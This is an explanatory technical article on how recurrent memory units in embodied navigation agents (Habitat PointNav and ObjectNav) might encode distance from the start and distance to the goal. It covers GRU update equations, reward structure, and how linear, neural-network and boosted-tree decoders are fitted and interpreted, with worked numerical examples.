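# Finding and testing single memory units that encode distance from the start and distance to the goal in navigation agents

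## Navigation agents, their memory units and the two distances

A navigation agent is a computer program that steers a body, usually a simulated robot, to a goal. At every step it takes in observations, such as a camera image, and chooses to go forward, turn left, turn right or stop. A neural network learns to make this choice through reinforcement learning instead of following hand-written rules. It makes many attempts in simulated houses, and a numerical reward makes it more likely to repeat moves that brought it closer to the goal.

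Many of these agents have a recurrent memory, a list of a few hundred numbers that the network recomputes at every step and uses to choose the next move. Each number is a unit, or neuron. Training determines how the units behave but does not label them, so an agent may navigate well without its makers knowing what a given unit encodes. A unit might plausibly encode the agent's distance from its start or its distance from the goal. In *What do navigation agents learn about their environment?*, Dwivedi, Roig and colleagues (2022) looked for both among the 512 units of their agents and got clearer results for the goal than for the start.

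### The tasks and their scores

Much of the work in this field uses Habitat, a simulator that moves an agent through 3D scans of real buildings. In *Habitat* (Savva, Kadian and colleagues, 2019), the agent is a cylinder 0.2 m across and 1.5 m tall. Its actions are to move forward 0.25 m, turn 10 degrees, or stop. An episode is one attempt to get from a random start to a goal, and it ends when the agent chooses to stop or after 500 actions.

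The two main tasks are PointNav (PointGoal navigation) and ObjectNav. In PointNav, the goal is a location given as coordinates, for example 5 m north and 3 m west of the start. In ObjectNav, the goal is any object of a named kind, such as a chair, and the agent has to search for it because it does not get the object's coordinates. In both tasks, the agent has no map and is tested in houses it never saw in training.

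*On Evaluation of Embodied Navigation Agents* (Anderson, Chang and colleagues, 2018) proposed the scoring that most later work adopted. An episode succeeds only if the agent chooses to stop close enough to the goal, so passing it by luck does not count. Habitat's PointNav requires stopping within 0.2 m. For ObjectNav, *ObjectNav Revisited* (Batra, Gokaslan and colleagues, 2020) suggested stopping within about 1 m of the object's surface, at a spot from which the camera can see it.

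Success alone ignores wasted walking, so the second score, Success weighted by Path Length (SPL), gives each successful episode a credit for efficiency:

```
SPL = (1/N) × sum over episodes of  S × L / max(P, L)
```

Here N is the number of episodes, S is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, L is the length of the shortest possible path, and P is the length of the path the agent took. Suppose an agent runs four episodes. In the first it walks the shortest path of 10 m and scores 1. In the second it walks 20 m against a shortest path of 10 m and scores 0.5. In the third it walks 8 m against a shortest path of 6 m and scores 0.75. In the fourth it stops half a metre short of the goal and scores 0. Its success rate is 3/4, or 0.75, and its SPL is 2.25/4, or about 0.56.

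Batra and colleagues point out that SPL gives an agent that walks 30 m and stops just outside the allowed radius the same zero as an agent that never moves, and that it does not penalize turning on the spot. A fall in SPL after units are switched off therefore shows that something went wrong, but not what.

At each training step, Savva and colleagues rewarded their agent by the reduction in its remaining walking distance to the goal, minus 0.01 for the time spent, and added a bonus of 10 on arrival. This reward doesn't include distance from the start, so if a trained agent tracks that distance anyway, it must help with something else.

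### The memory and how it updates

The agents of Dwivedi and colleagues, like many others, use a gated recurrent unit, or GRU. The name is unfortunate, since a GRU layer holds hundreds of units in the sense of single numbers. Chung, Gulcehre and colleagues (2014), in *Empirical Evaluation of Gated Recurrent Neural Networks on Sequence Modeling*, give its update in four lines:

```
z_t = σ(W_z x_t + U_z h_{t-1})            update gate
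r_t = σ(W_r x_t + U_r h_{t-1})            reset gate
ĥ_t = tanh(W x_t + U (r_t ⊙ h_{t-1}))     candidate
h_t = (1 - z_t) ⊙ h_{t-1} + z_t ⊙ ĥ_t     new memory
```

The vector x_t is the input to the memory at step t and contains the encoded image, the goal and often the previous action. The vector h_{t-1} is the memory from the previous step, and it is all zeros at the start of an episode. The W's and U's are matrices of weights that are learned in training and then stay fixed. The function σ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1, tanh maps it into the range from -1 to 1, and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry.

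The update gate z sets, separately for each unit, how much of the old value the candidate replaces, from almost none when z is near 0 to almost all when z is near 1. The reset gate r acts earlier, when the candidate is computed. If r is near 0, the candidate depends almost entirely on the present input. For example, a unit with an old value of 0.60, a candidate of -0.20 and an update gate of 0.1 has a new value of 0.9 × 0.60 + 0.1 × (-0.20) = 0.52.

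The last line of the update is a weighted average of the old memory and the candidate. The memory starts at 0 and every candidate lies between -1 and 1, so a GRU unit always stays between -1 and 1 and cannot store 12 metres as the number 12. Shortest paths in Habitat's PointNav episodes are up to 30 m long. To track a distance over that whole range, a unit would have to scale it down, for example to 0.03 per metre, or follow a curve that flattens at long distances.

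The step from memory to movement is simpler. A linear layer gives each action a score by multiplying every unit by a weight and adding up the results:

```
score(a) = b_a + A_{a,1} h_1 + A_{a,2} h_2 + ... + A_{a,512} h_512
```

The constant b_a and the weights A are learned in training. A softmax function turns the scores into probabilities, and the agent draws its next action from them. A unit affects behaviour in two ways. It raises or lowers the current action scores through its own weights, and it feeds the gates and candidates of all the other units at the next step, so a unit with tiny action weights can still strongly affect behaviour. The design is still in use. In *Advantage-Driven Explicit Memory for Social Navigation*, Park, Racca and colleagues (2026) built a robot agent for crowded spaces around a GRU whose memory feeds two linear layers, one for the action and one that estimates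 the reward still to come.

The other common design, the long short-term memory (LSTM), keeps two lists of numbers, the cell and the hidden state. A forget gate controls how much of the old cell content is kept, and an input gate independently controls how much new content is added. Because the LSTM can keep all of the old content and still add to it, a cell value can grow past 1. The hidden state is the tanh of the cell multiplied by an output gate, so it stays between -1 and 1.

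### Start distance, goal distance and frames of reference

The start distance, which Dwivedi and colleagues write as R_a, is the straight-line distance from the agent to where the episode began. The goal distance, R_t, is the straight-line distance from the agent to its target. Each distance has a matching direction, the angle between the way the agent faces and the line to that place, written θ_a for the start and θ_t for the goal.

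In an example floor plan, the start is at (0, 0) and the goal is at (6, 8), with coordinates in metres east and north of the start. The table shows an agent at a few possible moments.

| Agent's position and heading | R_a | R_t | Goal as seen from the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0), facing north | 0 m | 10 m | 8 m ahead, 6 m to the right |
| (6, 0), facing east | 6 m | 8 m | 8 m to the left |
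| (6, 0), facing north | 6 m | 8 m | 8 m straight ahead |
| (0, 6), facing north | 6 m | 6.3 m | 2 m ahead, 6 m to the right |

A displacement is a vector from one position to another, and a distance is the length of that vector, without its direction. The start distance R_a is 6 m at both (6, 0) and (0, 6), although one displacement from the start points east and the other north. A unit that encoded only R_a would have the same activation in both places. It could not guide the agent home, because every point on a circle of radius 6 m around the start has the same R_a.

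The second and third rows differ only by a quarter turn of the agent. In a world-centred frame, whose axes stay fixed to the floor, the goal is still 8 m to the north. In an agent-centred frame, whose axes turn with the body, it has moved from the agent's left to straight ahead. The turn changes neither distance. An agent that has to decide between turning and walking needs the agent-centred direction. In these tasks the world-centred frame is usually set separately for each episode, with its origin at the start position and its axes aligned to the first heading.

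Straight-line distance also doesn't account for walls. An agent can stand 1 m from its goal with a wall between them and still have 12 m of corridor to walk. Anderson and colleagues therefore recommend measuring closeness by geodesic distance, the length of the shortest walkable path, and Habitat's reward also uses it. The two distances usually differ noticeably. Savva and colleagues removed most episodes whose shortest path was less than 10% longer than the straight line, which cut the share of these easy episodes in one set of houses from 37% to 10%. A unit that tracks the walking distance to the goal could look like a slightly noisy unit for R_t.

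### What the sensors report

Most of these numbers come from the GPS+compass sensor, a simulated device that usually has no error. Batra and colleagues define it as reporting the agent's position and heading relative to the start. Many agents process this reading before it reaches the network, so knowing that an agent has the sensor is not enough to know what its network receives.

PointNav processing usually subtracts the agent's position from the goal's and rotates the result into the agent-centred frame. *How to Train PointGoal Navigation Agents on a (Sample and Compute) Budget* (Wijmans, Essa and Batra, 2020) describes this step for GRU agents, which receive the distance r and angle θ to the goal at every step. *DD-PPO* (Wijmans, Kadian and colleagues, 2019) uses the same processing for an LSTM agent that trained for 2.5 billion steps and then failed in only about one test episode in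 a thousand. The PointNav agents of Dwivedi and colleagues also receive the goal distance at every step. In all of these agents, a unit that tracks goal distance may be doing little more than passing along an input.

An agent can also receive its position relative to the start directly as input. *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents* (Wijmans, Savva and colleagues, 2023) trained agents that have no camera and receive the goal's coordinates relative to the start, along with their own current position and heading in the same frame. The distance from the start can be computed by applying Pythagoras' theorem to the agent's position, while the distance to the goal first requires subtracting that position from the goal's coordinates. The agents also receive the goal distance directly, but it is capped at 0.5 m, so it changes only within the last half metre. The robot agent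 of Park and colleagues also works from its position relative to the start, and it receives a goal vector once, at the beginning.

ObjectNav agents never receive their distance to the goal. Some receive their position relative to the start, as in the 2020 challenge that Batra and colleagues describe and in the test set-up of *GG-Nav* (2026). Others, such as the ObjectNav agents in *RobustNav* (2021), receive only camera images and the name of the goal object. Any unit that tracks distance to the goal therefore has to derive it from the camera images.

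The difference between inputs matters because one distance does not determine the other. An agent that began 10 m from its goal and is now 8 m from it could be anywhere from 2 m to 18 m from its start. To narrow that range, the network has to combine the current distance to the goal with the initial one and with all the turns in between.

Path integration means keeping track of position by adding up one's own movements. Biologists use the term for animals such as desert ants, which can walk a winding route out from the nest and head straight back. In principle, an agent only has to add each turn to a running heading and, at every forward step, add 0.25 m in the direction of that heading. Savva and colleagues note that, without noise or collisions, this makes giving the agent the goal's position once as good as updating it at every step. Collisions make the sum inaccurate because an agent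 that grazes a wall slides along it and ends up somewhere other than 0.25 m ahead.

It is less clear how well trained networks do this on their own. Zhao, Agrawal and colleagues (2021), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Visual Odometry Techniques for Embodied PointGoal Navigation*, report that agents with 99.6% success fell to 0.3% when the GPS+compass sensor was removed and realistic noise was added to camera and movement. Because both changes were made together, the drop cannot be attributed to the missing sensor alone, and the agents had never needed to navigate without it. Adding a module that estimates movement from successive images raised success to 71.7%. The evidence on standard recurrent networks is mixed. *Spatially-Enhanced Recurrent Memory for Long-Range Mapless Navigation via End-to-End Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that GRUs and LSTMs capture order in time but memorise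 spatial information poorly. In *High-rank connectivity scaffolds support precision and generalisation in recurrent neural networks* (2026), recurrent agents on a virtual track learned to stop in a reward zone that was unmarked on half the trials. They still found the zone at speeds they had not met in training, which a network that only counted time could not have done.

A unit that tracks one distance is hard to interpret. If the agent in the floor plan walks straight from (0, 0) to (6, 8), its start distance and goal distance always add up to 10 m. A unit that tracks one therefore tracks the other in reverse, and a unit that only counts steps would look much the same. Does any single unit encode one of these distances, and how could we tell?

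## How a memory unit can come to carry a distance

In a memory of 512 units, some will correlate with any given distance by chance, so before looking inside an agent, it helps to work out how a distance could get into the memory and which distances the agent should learn to store. A unit can copy a sensor reading, add up the agent's movements, or combine a reading stored at the first step with the current one. A copying unit holds no information about earlier steps, a unit that adds up movements tends to drift, and a unit that combines readings depends on another unit that stays constant for the whole episode.

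### Copying a sensor reading

The usual PointNav agent receives the goal distance r at every step as part of its input x_t. Suppose training has given one unit the following weights. In the candidate line the unit has a weight of 0.1 on r and zero on everything else, including the old memory. In the update gate it has only a constant of 4. Practical GRUs add such constants, called biases, to every sum, and *Learning Phrase Representations using RNN Encoder-Decoder for Statistical Machine Translation* (2014), the paper that introduced the GRU, omits them only to keep its equations uncluttered. The unit's update then becomes:

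```
z   = σ(4) = 0.982
ĥ   = tanh(0.1 r)
h_t = 0.018 h_{t-1} + 0.982 tanh(0.1 r)
```

At 5 m from the goal the unit settles at 0.462. If the agent then steps 0.25 m straight toward the goal, the candidate is tanh(0.475) = 0.442 and the unit moves to 0.443. After two updates only 0.03% of an old value remains, so this unit is part of the memory but keeps almost nothing from earlier steps. The 2014 paper uses the opposite gate convention, with z near 1 keeping the old value, so anyone who reads gate values from an agent has to check which convention its software follows.

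A real agent first passes the goal reading through an embedding layer, which spreads r over several numbers before it reaches the GRU. Random weights also do this, so many units in an untrained GRU will partly encode r. Dwivedi and colleagues could predict goal distance from the memories of both trained and untrained PointNav agents, but not after they replaced the sensor reading with noise.

The tanh makes a copying unit less sensitive to distance at long range. With a weight of 0.1, one 0.25 m step changes the unit by 0.024 when the goal is 2 m away and by 0.00025 when it is 30 m away. *Machine-learned topological transport of magnetic colloids* (2026) describes a network that steers tiny magnetic particles to a target, using a bounded distance, d_0 tanh(d/d_0), as input instead of the plain distance d. With d_0 = 10 m, this is the copying unit's curve multiplied by 10. The designers chose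 the bounded input because they reasoned that, far from the target, the exact distance is irrelevant and the direction determines the move. They also found that it made training more stable. A unit that flattens at long range may therefore carry all the distance information that an agent can use.

### Getting a length out of coordinates

Some agents, such as the blind agents of Wijmans and colleagues, receive coordinates instead of a distance. A displacement d = (x, y) has length √(x² + y²), and no weighted sum ax + by can equal this length for every d, because reversing d flips the sign of the sum but leaves the length unchanged. Passing the sum through a single tanh does not help, because along any straight line through the origin the output only rises, only falls or stays flat, while the distance falls to zero and then rises.

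Several units together can do it. Let u be a vector of length 1 pointing in some direction. The product d·u measures how far d reaches along u, and it equals |d| cos φ, where φ is the angle between the two. Averaging its absolute value over all directions gives:

```
average of |d·u| = |d| × (1/2π) × ∫ |cos φ| dφ     (φ from 0 to 2π)
                 = |d| × 4/(2π)
                 = (2/π) |d|  ≈  0.637 |d|
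```

The integral is 4 because each quarter of the circle contributes 1. The answer does not depend on which way d points, so multiplying the average by π/2 returns the length. A network has only so many units and has to make do with a few directions, which makes the average wobble as d turns. For a displacement 10 m long and evenly spaced directions, it stays within these bounds:

| Directions in the average | Lowest value | Highest value |
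|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.00 m | 7.07 m |
| 4 | 6.04 m | 6.53 m |
| 8 | 6.28 m | 6.41 m |
| all | 6.37 m | 6.37 m |

For a displacement d of fixed length, the sum of |d·u| over four evenly spaced directions u varies by only about 8% as d rotates. A pair of tanh units can approximate each absolute value. If p is a scaled d·u, then tanh(p - 1) - tanh(p + 1) + 1.52 is about 0 at p = 0, 0.56 at p = ±1 and 1.29 at p = ±2, which is a rounded V. Four directions need eight units, and a ninth can add their outputs one step later, because GRU units read each other only through the previous step's memory.

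Only the ninth unit would look like a distance unit, while the other eight would seem to respond to position along some axis. The ninth is optional, because the linear action layer can add up the eight itself. An agent could then use a distance without any unit in its memory encoding it.

### Adding up movements

An agent without a position sensor has to integrate its path, so its memory has to hold running totals of its heading and its coordinates x and y. A GRU unit is poorly suited to holding x or y, because a single gate, z, controls both how much of the old total it keeps and how much of the new step it adds. Suppose z is 0.1, so the unit keeps 0.9 of its old value and adds 0.1 of the candidate, tanh(h_{t-1} + movement). While the agent turns on the spot, the movement term is zero and the total should not change. But a unit at 0.5 has a candidate of tanh(0.5) = 0.462, so its next value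 is 0.496, and after 100 such steps it has fallen to about 0.31. A larger weight on h_{t-1} can cancel this leak at one positive value but not at the others. A smaller z slows the leak but also reduces the most that one step can add. The LSTM avoids this conflict because it has separate forget and input gates.

*Mitigating Error Accumulation in Continuous Navigation via Memory-Augmented Kalman Filtering* (2026) uses a GRU to predict the agent's motion and acknowledges that it may lose information over very long horizons. To reduce drift, the method corrects each prediction against retrieved memories.

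Recurrent networks can nevertheless learn to track position when trained directly to do so. Kanitscheider and Fiete (2016), in *Training recurrent networks to generate hypotheses about how the brain solves hard navigation problems*, gave 256 LSTM units the noisy speed and heading of a simulated rat that could sense walls only by touch. In the hardest version, each trial used a new polygonal room, and the network had to report the rat's position relative to its starting point. The network used wall contacts to correct its estimate, and its error was only about 50% larger than that of a statistical tracker that knew the room's shape in advance. Plain path integration did far worse than the network, because its errors grow without limit as the noise adds up.

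Cueva and Wei (2018), in *Emergence of grid-like representations by training recurrent neural networks to perform spatial localization*, used 100 tanh units, with speed and heading as inputs and a linear readout of x and y. They sorted the units by where in the arena each was active. Some responded at the points of a regular lattice, others in bands or along a wall, and most of the rest had stable but irregular patterns. Distance from the start is not among these types, although the simulated animal always began at the centre, so its x and y fix that distance exactly. Both studies trained their networks on the error in the reported position, whereas a navigation agent gets only a reward. The results therefore show what recurrent networks can do, but not what they will do when trained as part of an agent.

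### Combining the first reading with the current one

An agent that receives the goal distance and direction at every step can work out its start distance without counting a single forward step. Put the origin at the goal. Let s be the vector from the goal to the start, with length D, and p the vector from the goal to the agent, with length R_t. The angle between them, at the goal, is β. The displacement from the start to the agent is p - s, and multiplying out its squared length gives the law of cosines:

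```
R_a² = |p - s|² = |p|² + |s|² - 2 p·s
     = R_t² + D² - 2 D R_t cos β
```

If D = 4 m and R_t = 2 m, then R_a = √(20 - 16 cos β). At β = 0 the agent is on the straight line between start and goal, and R_a is 2 m. At 60 degrees R_a is 3.46 m. At 180 degrees the agent is 2 m past the goal, and R_a is 6 m. The goal distance R_t is the same in all three cases.

The angle β comes from the direction sensor and a running count of turns. The agent's heading plus the goal's direction relative to the agent gives the goal's direction in the world-centred frame, and β is the change in that direction since the first step. In the floor plan with the goal at (6, 8), the goal first lies 36.9 degrees to the right of north, and from (6, 0) it lies due north. So β is 36.9 degrees, and R_a² = 100 + 64 - 160 × 0.8 = 36, which gives the correct 6 m. A collision makes a count of forward steps wrong but doesn't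 affect the count of turns. Turning errors do affect the result, and one missed 10-degree turn would change the 3.46 m above to 3.81 m.

The network also needs D, which the sensor provides only at the start. A unit can store it by opening its gate at the first step and closing it afterwards. For example, the gate can have a bias of 4 and a weight of -12 on a second unit that jumps from 0 to about 0.95 after the first step and stays there. At the first step the memory is all zeros, so z = σ(4) = 0.982 and the unit moves almost all the way to its candidate value, tanh(0.1 D). From then on z = σ(4 - 11.4), about 0.0006, so the stored value fades slowly toward the current candidate, by 6% over 100 steps and 26% over 500. Such a unit would be nearly constant within an episode but would differ between episodes that begin at different distances from the goal, so a unit with the same value in every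 episode cannot be storing D.

A simpler calculation ignores the angle and uses D - R_t, the progress made so far. This equals R_a only while the agent walks straight toward the goal. In the 60-degree case it gives 2 m instead of 3.46 m. Dwivedi and colleagues suspected something similar in their PointNav agents, where a decoder could predict the distance from the start using the agent's memory. They proposed that the decoder might be combining a constant unit with one that encodes the target.

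### What the reward favours

Being able to compute a distance is no reason for training to produce it. The reward of Savva and colleagues pays for each metre by which the remaining walking distance shrinks. Next to the layer that chooses actions, the agents of Dwivedi and colleagues have one that estimates the reward still to come, and training keeps pushing that estimate to be accurate. Suppose the agent has g metres of straight corridor left and walks them without turning. It will collect g for its progress and 10 on arrival, and it will lose 0.01 on each of g/0.25 steps:

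```
reward to come = g + 10 - 0.01 × (g / 0.25) = 10 + 0.96 g
```

The undiscounted return is 19.6 when the walking distance to the goal, g, is 10 m and 14.8 when it is 5 m. Training usually discounts later rewards, which makes the relationship nonlinear, but the return is still a function of g. A linear layer therefore has to combine memory units into a signal that follows g at every step.

Start distance is not in the formula, so two agents at the same spot, with the same heading and the same goal, have the same expected reward even if one began 2 m away and the other 20 m away. Dwivedi and colleagues looked for start distance anyway, because remembering how far it has travelled might help an agent avoid places it has already searched. An agent that receives the goal's coordinates only once also needs its position relative to the start, but this requires the full displacement and not only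 its length. Designers can change the incentives by adding a training target. For example, some agents in the game Craftax learn to predict their own displacement.

All this is inferred from the reward. A network may hold information it has no use for, as the untrained ones do, and may lack information that would help it. The results for the ObjectNav agents of Dwivedi and colleagues fit the argument, since start distance was no easier to predict from their memories than from those of untrained copies. The results for their PointNav agents are less clear. Start distance was predictable from their memories, but only when the GPS sensor was working, which would also happen if the decoder were computing start distance from goal readings.

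### Task, actions and the form of the code

Vijayabaskaran and Cheng (2022), in *Navigation task and action space drive the emergence of egocentric and allocentric spatial representations*, tested how the task shapes the units. Their agent saw camera images of a simulated room 2.75 m square. In the guidance task, the goal was an unmarked spot that never moved, and the agent had to find it using the colours of the walls. In the aiming task, a red cylinder marked the goal and moved every ten trials. The agent used either world-centred actions, such as moving north, or agent-centred ones, such as turning left. It received +1 at the goal and -1 for each step. It got no reward for moving closer to the goal, but its total future reward still depended on how many steps remained.

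They then mapped the activity of the 50 units just before the output. Aiming with agent-centred actions produced mostly egocentric vector units, each of which is active when the cue lies at a particular distance and direction from the agent. Aiming with world-centred actions produced far fewer. Guidance with world-centred actions produced place-like units, which are active in one part of the room whichever way the agent faces, but guidance with agent-centred actions produced none. The types of units that emerged therefore depended on both the task and the action set. Noise in single place-like units did the most damage in guidance with world-centred actions, while in aiming, noise in a single unit of any type was catastrophic.

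Habitat agents turn and step forward, and their goal changes every episode, so the closest match to their task is aiming with agent-centred actions. This suggests that their units would encode goal distance together with direction. The analogy is loose, though, because this network had no recurrent memory. The classification also had no category for units whose activity rises steadily with distance in every direction, which is the kind that researchers looking for a goal-distance unit hope to find.

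### Does a policy need the distance?

The formula for the reward to come applies to the layer that estimates reward, and the layer that chooses moves may need much less information. In *IntentReact*, Jiao, Lu and colleagues (2026) used a controller that takes in the objects in view, each marked with its path distance to the goal, and picks the next point to head for. Adding an arrow toward the next object on the route raised its SPL from 57.84 to 66.54, on a scale of 100. Reducing the arrow to the quadrant it pointed into gave 66.16, and adding the remaining path distance to the full arrow gave 65.42. In the full system, a fixed error of up to 20 degrees in the arrow made almost no difference.

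The plain arrow succeeded in 78 of 108 episodes and the other two versions in 76 each, which is too close to rank them but shows no sizeable gain from distance. The test understates how useful distance is to a PointNav agent, because the controller already had path distances for the objects it saw and the simulator ended each episode within 1 m of the goal. A PointNav agent has to decide to stop within 0.2 m of the goal, and it cannot work out when from direction alone. A copying unit with a weight of 0.1 changes by only 0.02 over those last 0.2 m. With a weight of 1 it would change by 0.2, but it would be flat beyond about 3 m. An agent might do best with different units for near and far distances, in which case no single unit would follow goal distance over the whole range.

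A policy that learns from recorded runs can also manage without ready-made distances when it knows exactly where it is. In *Do Better Goal Representations Improve Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning?*, Sakib, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) described each goal in a simulated maze by its exact shortest-path distances from a set of landmarks. In one large maze, this gave 30.0% success, and a random code with no distance information gave 31.9%. Describing the agent's own position in finer detail raised success in the same maze from 32% to 84%. Each goal's code is fixed, unlike a running reading of R_t. In *Direction-Conditioned Policies for Online Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, Swaminathan, Gondha and colleagues (2026) got higher success on seven of nine tasks by replacing raw goal coordinates with a direction and a distance in a learned space, but they always supplied the two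 together, so the gain cannot be attributed to either one alone.

Agents seem able to form spatial information without being rewarded for getting closer to the goal. Jin and Jia (2025), in *Embodied World Models Emerge from Navigational Task in Open-Ended Environments*, trained a recurrent agent in mazes with only sparse rewards. The agent's activity aligned with a description of the paths it took, and disturbing the most informative dimensions of that activity sharply worsened its navigation. Because they compared whole paths with whole patterns of activity, their analysis does not isolate distance from the start or distance to the goal.

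*Reasoning in visual navigation of end-to-end trained agents* (Janny, Poirier and colleagues, 2025) gives the clearest case of an indirect benefit. It analysed 262 episodes with a real, fast-moving robot. The agent receives its own estimated position and the goal's position, both relative to the start, and has to compute the current goal vector itself. It is rewarded for getting closer to the goal but not for knowing where the robot is. The agent nevertheless learned realistic dynamics of its own motion. It predicted its movement and corrected the prediction with sensor readings, much as a Kalman filter does. Tracking position relative to the start is useful to this agent because the goal vector depends on it. A PointNav agent that receives the goal vector at every step has no such need, so if start distance turns up in its memory, the likelier sources are a combination of goal readings or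 chance.

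## Recording the agent and testing whether a distance can be decoded

A decoder is a separate model that predicts a quantity, here a distance, from the agent's memory without changing the agent. If no decoder can recover a distance, there is little point in looking for the unit that encodes it. Researchers first choose the paths the agent will follow, and at every step they log the value of every unit and the true distances. They set aside some episodes and some rooms for testing and fit the decoder on the rest. Then they repeat the procedure on an untrained copy of the agent and on the trained agent with one sensor disabled at a time.

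### Choosing the paths

The trained agent's own test runs make the two distances hard to tell apart, because a good agent walks nearly straight to its goal, and on a straight run of length D the start distance is always D - R_t. The table shows a 10 m run in strides of 0.25 m, along with the value of the copying unit described earlier, tanh(0.1 R_t).

| Steps taken | Start distance R_a | Goal distance R_t | Copying unit |
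|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 m | 10 m | 0.76 |
| 10 | 2.5 m | 7.5 m | 0.64 |
| 20 | 5 m | 5 m | 0.46 |
| 30 | 7.5 m | 2.5 m | 0.24 |
| 40 | 10 m | 0 m | 0.00 |

This unit depends only on goal distance. Over the five rows, its correlation is 0.99 with goal distance and -0.99 with start distance, so a plot against start distance would make it look like a start unit whose value falls with distance. A decoder could compute either distance from it.

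Mixing runs of different lengths helps a little. If some runs are 4 m long and others 10 m, a goal distance of 3 m can mean a start distance of 1 m or 7 m, so the decoder also needs the run length D. But a unit that stores the first goal distance reading can supply D, and the decoder can then get the start distance by subtracting the unit that holds the current goal distance.

Detours weaken the link much more, for example when the goal is back at (6, 8) and the agent walks 12 m east, 8 m north and 6 m west to reach it.

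| Position | Start distance R_a | Goal distance R_t | Copying unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 m | 10 m | 0.76 |
| (6, 0) | 6 m | 8 m | 0.66 |
| (12, 0) | 12 m | 10 m | 0.76 |
| (12, 8) | 14.4 m | 6 m | 0.54 |
| (6, 8) | 10 m | 0 m | 0.00 |

The unit's correlation with goal distance is still 0.99, but with start distance it is now only -0.31.

### Replaying human paths

Dwivedi, Roig and colleagues (2022) released the recordings behind their *iSEE* (Interpretability System for Embodied agEnts) study, along with the code that fits the decoders. They moved the agents along paths that people had taken while exploring the rooms. At each step, the agent receives the image and sensor readings for the person's position and updates its memory as usual. The next position comes from the person's recorded path, whatever action the agent prefers.

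Exploratory paths contain many detours. Replaying them also gives every agent the same inputs, which matters for comparisons. If the agents chose their own movements, an untrained agent would stay near its start while a trained one crossed the room, and the distances to decode would cover quite different ranges for the two agents.

Forced replay has drawbacks, however. The agent was trained on paths it chose, so a meandering human path can put its memory into states that never arise when it navigates. A distance might be decodable in replay but not in the agent's own runs, or vice versa. If the network takes its previous action as an input, it now receives actions it did not choose. And because the agent no longer controls its movements, the recording can't show whether it stops too early when its memory underestimates the distance to the goal.

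Some agents explore without being forced to. In *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues (2025) recorded agents that forage for food and water in ForageWorld, a modified version of the game Craftax. These agents wander outward from their start in widening loops and later return to places where they found food. On these paths, distance from the start varies separately from most other quantities, but not from position in the arena, because every episode begins at the centre.

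### Logging and splitting the data

The log has one row per step, with a column for each of the 512 units and further columns for ground-truth values from the simulator, which Dwivedi and colleagues call concepts. Besides the distances and directions, these include whether the spot two grid cells ahead is free to walk on and whether the target is in view. The distances should come from the simulator because the agent's sensors may be noisy or absent.

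The replayed paths gave about 28,000 samples from 59 episodes, or roughly 475 steps per episode. Neighbouring steps are almost copies of each other, because the agent moves at most one stride and many units barely change. If the correlation between samples shrinks by the same factor ρ with each step between them, a standard correction gives the number of independent samples they are worth:

```
n_eff = n × (1 - ρ) / (1 + ρ)
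```

If ρ = 0.99, 28,000 samples carry about as much information as 140 independent ones. ρ varies between quantities, but a linear decoder on 512 units has 513 parameters to fit, so overfitting is a real risk. A quantity that stays constant within an episode, such as the initial distance to the goal, has only 59 values, however many steps the log contains.

This is why researchers split the data by episode. If they instead assigned 80% of steps to training at random, about 96% of the test steps would have an immediate neighbour in the training set, with nearly the same memory and a distance that differs by at most one stride. A decoder could then score well by finding the most similar training row and copying its distance.

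Splitting by room guards against another shortcut. Episodes in the same kitchen share the same fridge and table, so if most of them begin by the door, a memory that only reflects whether the fridge is in view will predict start distance quite well in that kitchen but fail in other kitchens.

Simmons-Edler and colleagues separated their data less strictly, training their decoders on the first 75% of the steps in each episode and testing them on the last 25%. This removes nearly all the neighbouring pairs, but the test steps come from arenas that the decoder was trained on. To check that the decoders did not rely on details of particular arenas, the researchers varied the number of arenas in the data.

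### What success with each decoder proves

The simplest decoder is linear, a weighted sum of the units like the agent's own action scores. Simmons-Edler and colleagues used a version called ridge regression, which also penalizes large weights a_i:

```
minimise:    sum of (true - prediction)² + α × sum of a_i²
```

The penalty α matters because some units stay inactive for whole episodes, and without it their weights could take almost any value. The usual score is R²:

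```
R² = 1 - sum of (true - prediction)² / sum of (true - mean)²
```

A perfect decoder scores 1, one that always guesses the average distance scores 0, and a worse one scores below 0.

Small neural networks and boosted trees, explained below, can compute much more than a weighted sum. They can therefore find information that a weighted sum misses, but their success is weaker evidence that the agent has that information in a usable form.

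| Decoder | What it can compute | What a good score shows |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | A weighted sum of units | One linear layer, such as the agent's own action layer, could read off the distance |
| Small neural network | Curves and products of several units | The memory contains enough to work out the distance, possibly with the decoder doing the work |
| Boosted trees | Sums of threshold rules on units | The same, and flattened units are less of a problem |

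Suppose one memory unit is proportional to the agent's x coordinate and another to its y coordinate, both relative to the start. A linear decoder recovers the displacement from the start almost perfectly but fails on the distance, because no weighted sum of x and y equals a length. A neural network decodes both, but it computes the square root of x² + y² itself, and the agent never computed the distance. A poor linear score therefore doesn't rule out that the distance is easy to compute from the memory, and a good score from a neural network or boosted trees doesn't show that any single unit follows the distance.

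### Boosted trees, step by step

The iSEE code uses XGBoost, a library for gradient-boosted trees. A regression tree sorts samples into groups by comparing unit activations with thresholds, then predicts one value for each group. Boosting sums the predictions of many small trees, each fitted to the errors left by the trees before it.

The table shows the method applied to four samples of the copying unit from the straight run. The thresholds are 0.55 for the first tree, 0.70 for the second and 0.35 for the third. The decoder adds half of each tree's output.

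| Unit | True R_t | Initial guess | After tree 1 | After tree 2 | After tree 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.76 | 10 m | 6.25 | 7.50 | 8.75 | 9.10 |
| 0.64 | 7.5 m | 6.25 | 7.50 | 7.08 | 7.43 |
| 0.46 | 5 m | 6.25 | 5.00 | 4.58 | 4.93 |
| 0.24 | 2.5 m | 6.25 | 5.00 | 4.58 | 3.54 |
| Sum of squared errors | | 31.25 | 12.50 | 6.25 | 1.91 |

The initial prediction is the average distance, which leaves errors of 3.75, 1.25, -1.25 and -3.75. The algorithm tries every threshold and keeps the one that splits the samples into two groups with the most similar errors within each group. A threshold of 0.55 puts the two high samples, with an average error of 2.5, in one group and the two low samples, with an average error of -2.5, in the other. The algorithm adds half of each group's average error to its prediction, so the predictions become 7.5 and 5. The second tree repeats the process on the new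 errors of 2.5, 0, 0 and -2.5 and separates the highest sample from the rest. The third tree separates the lowest.

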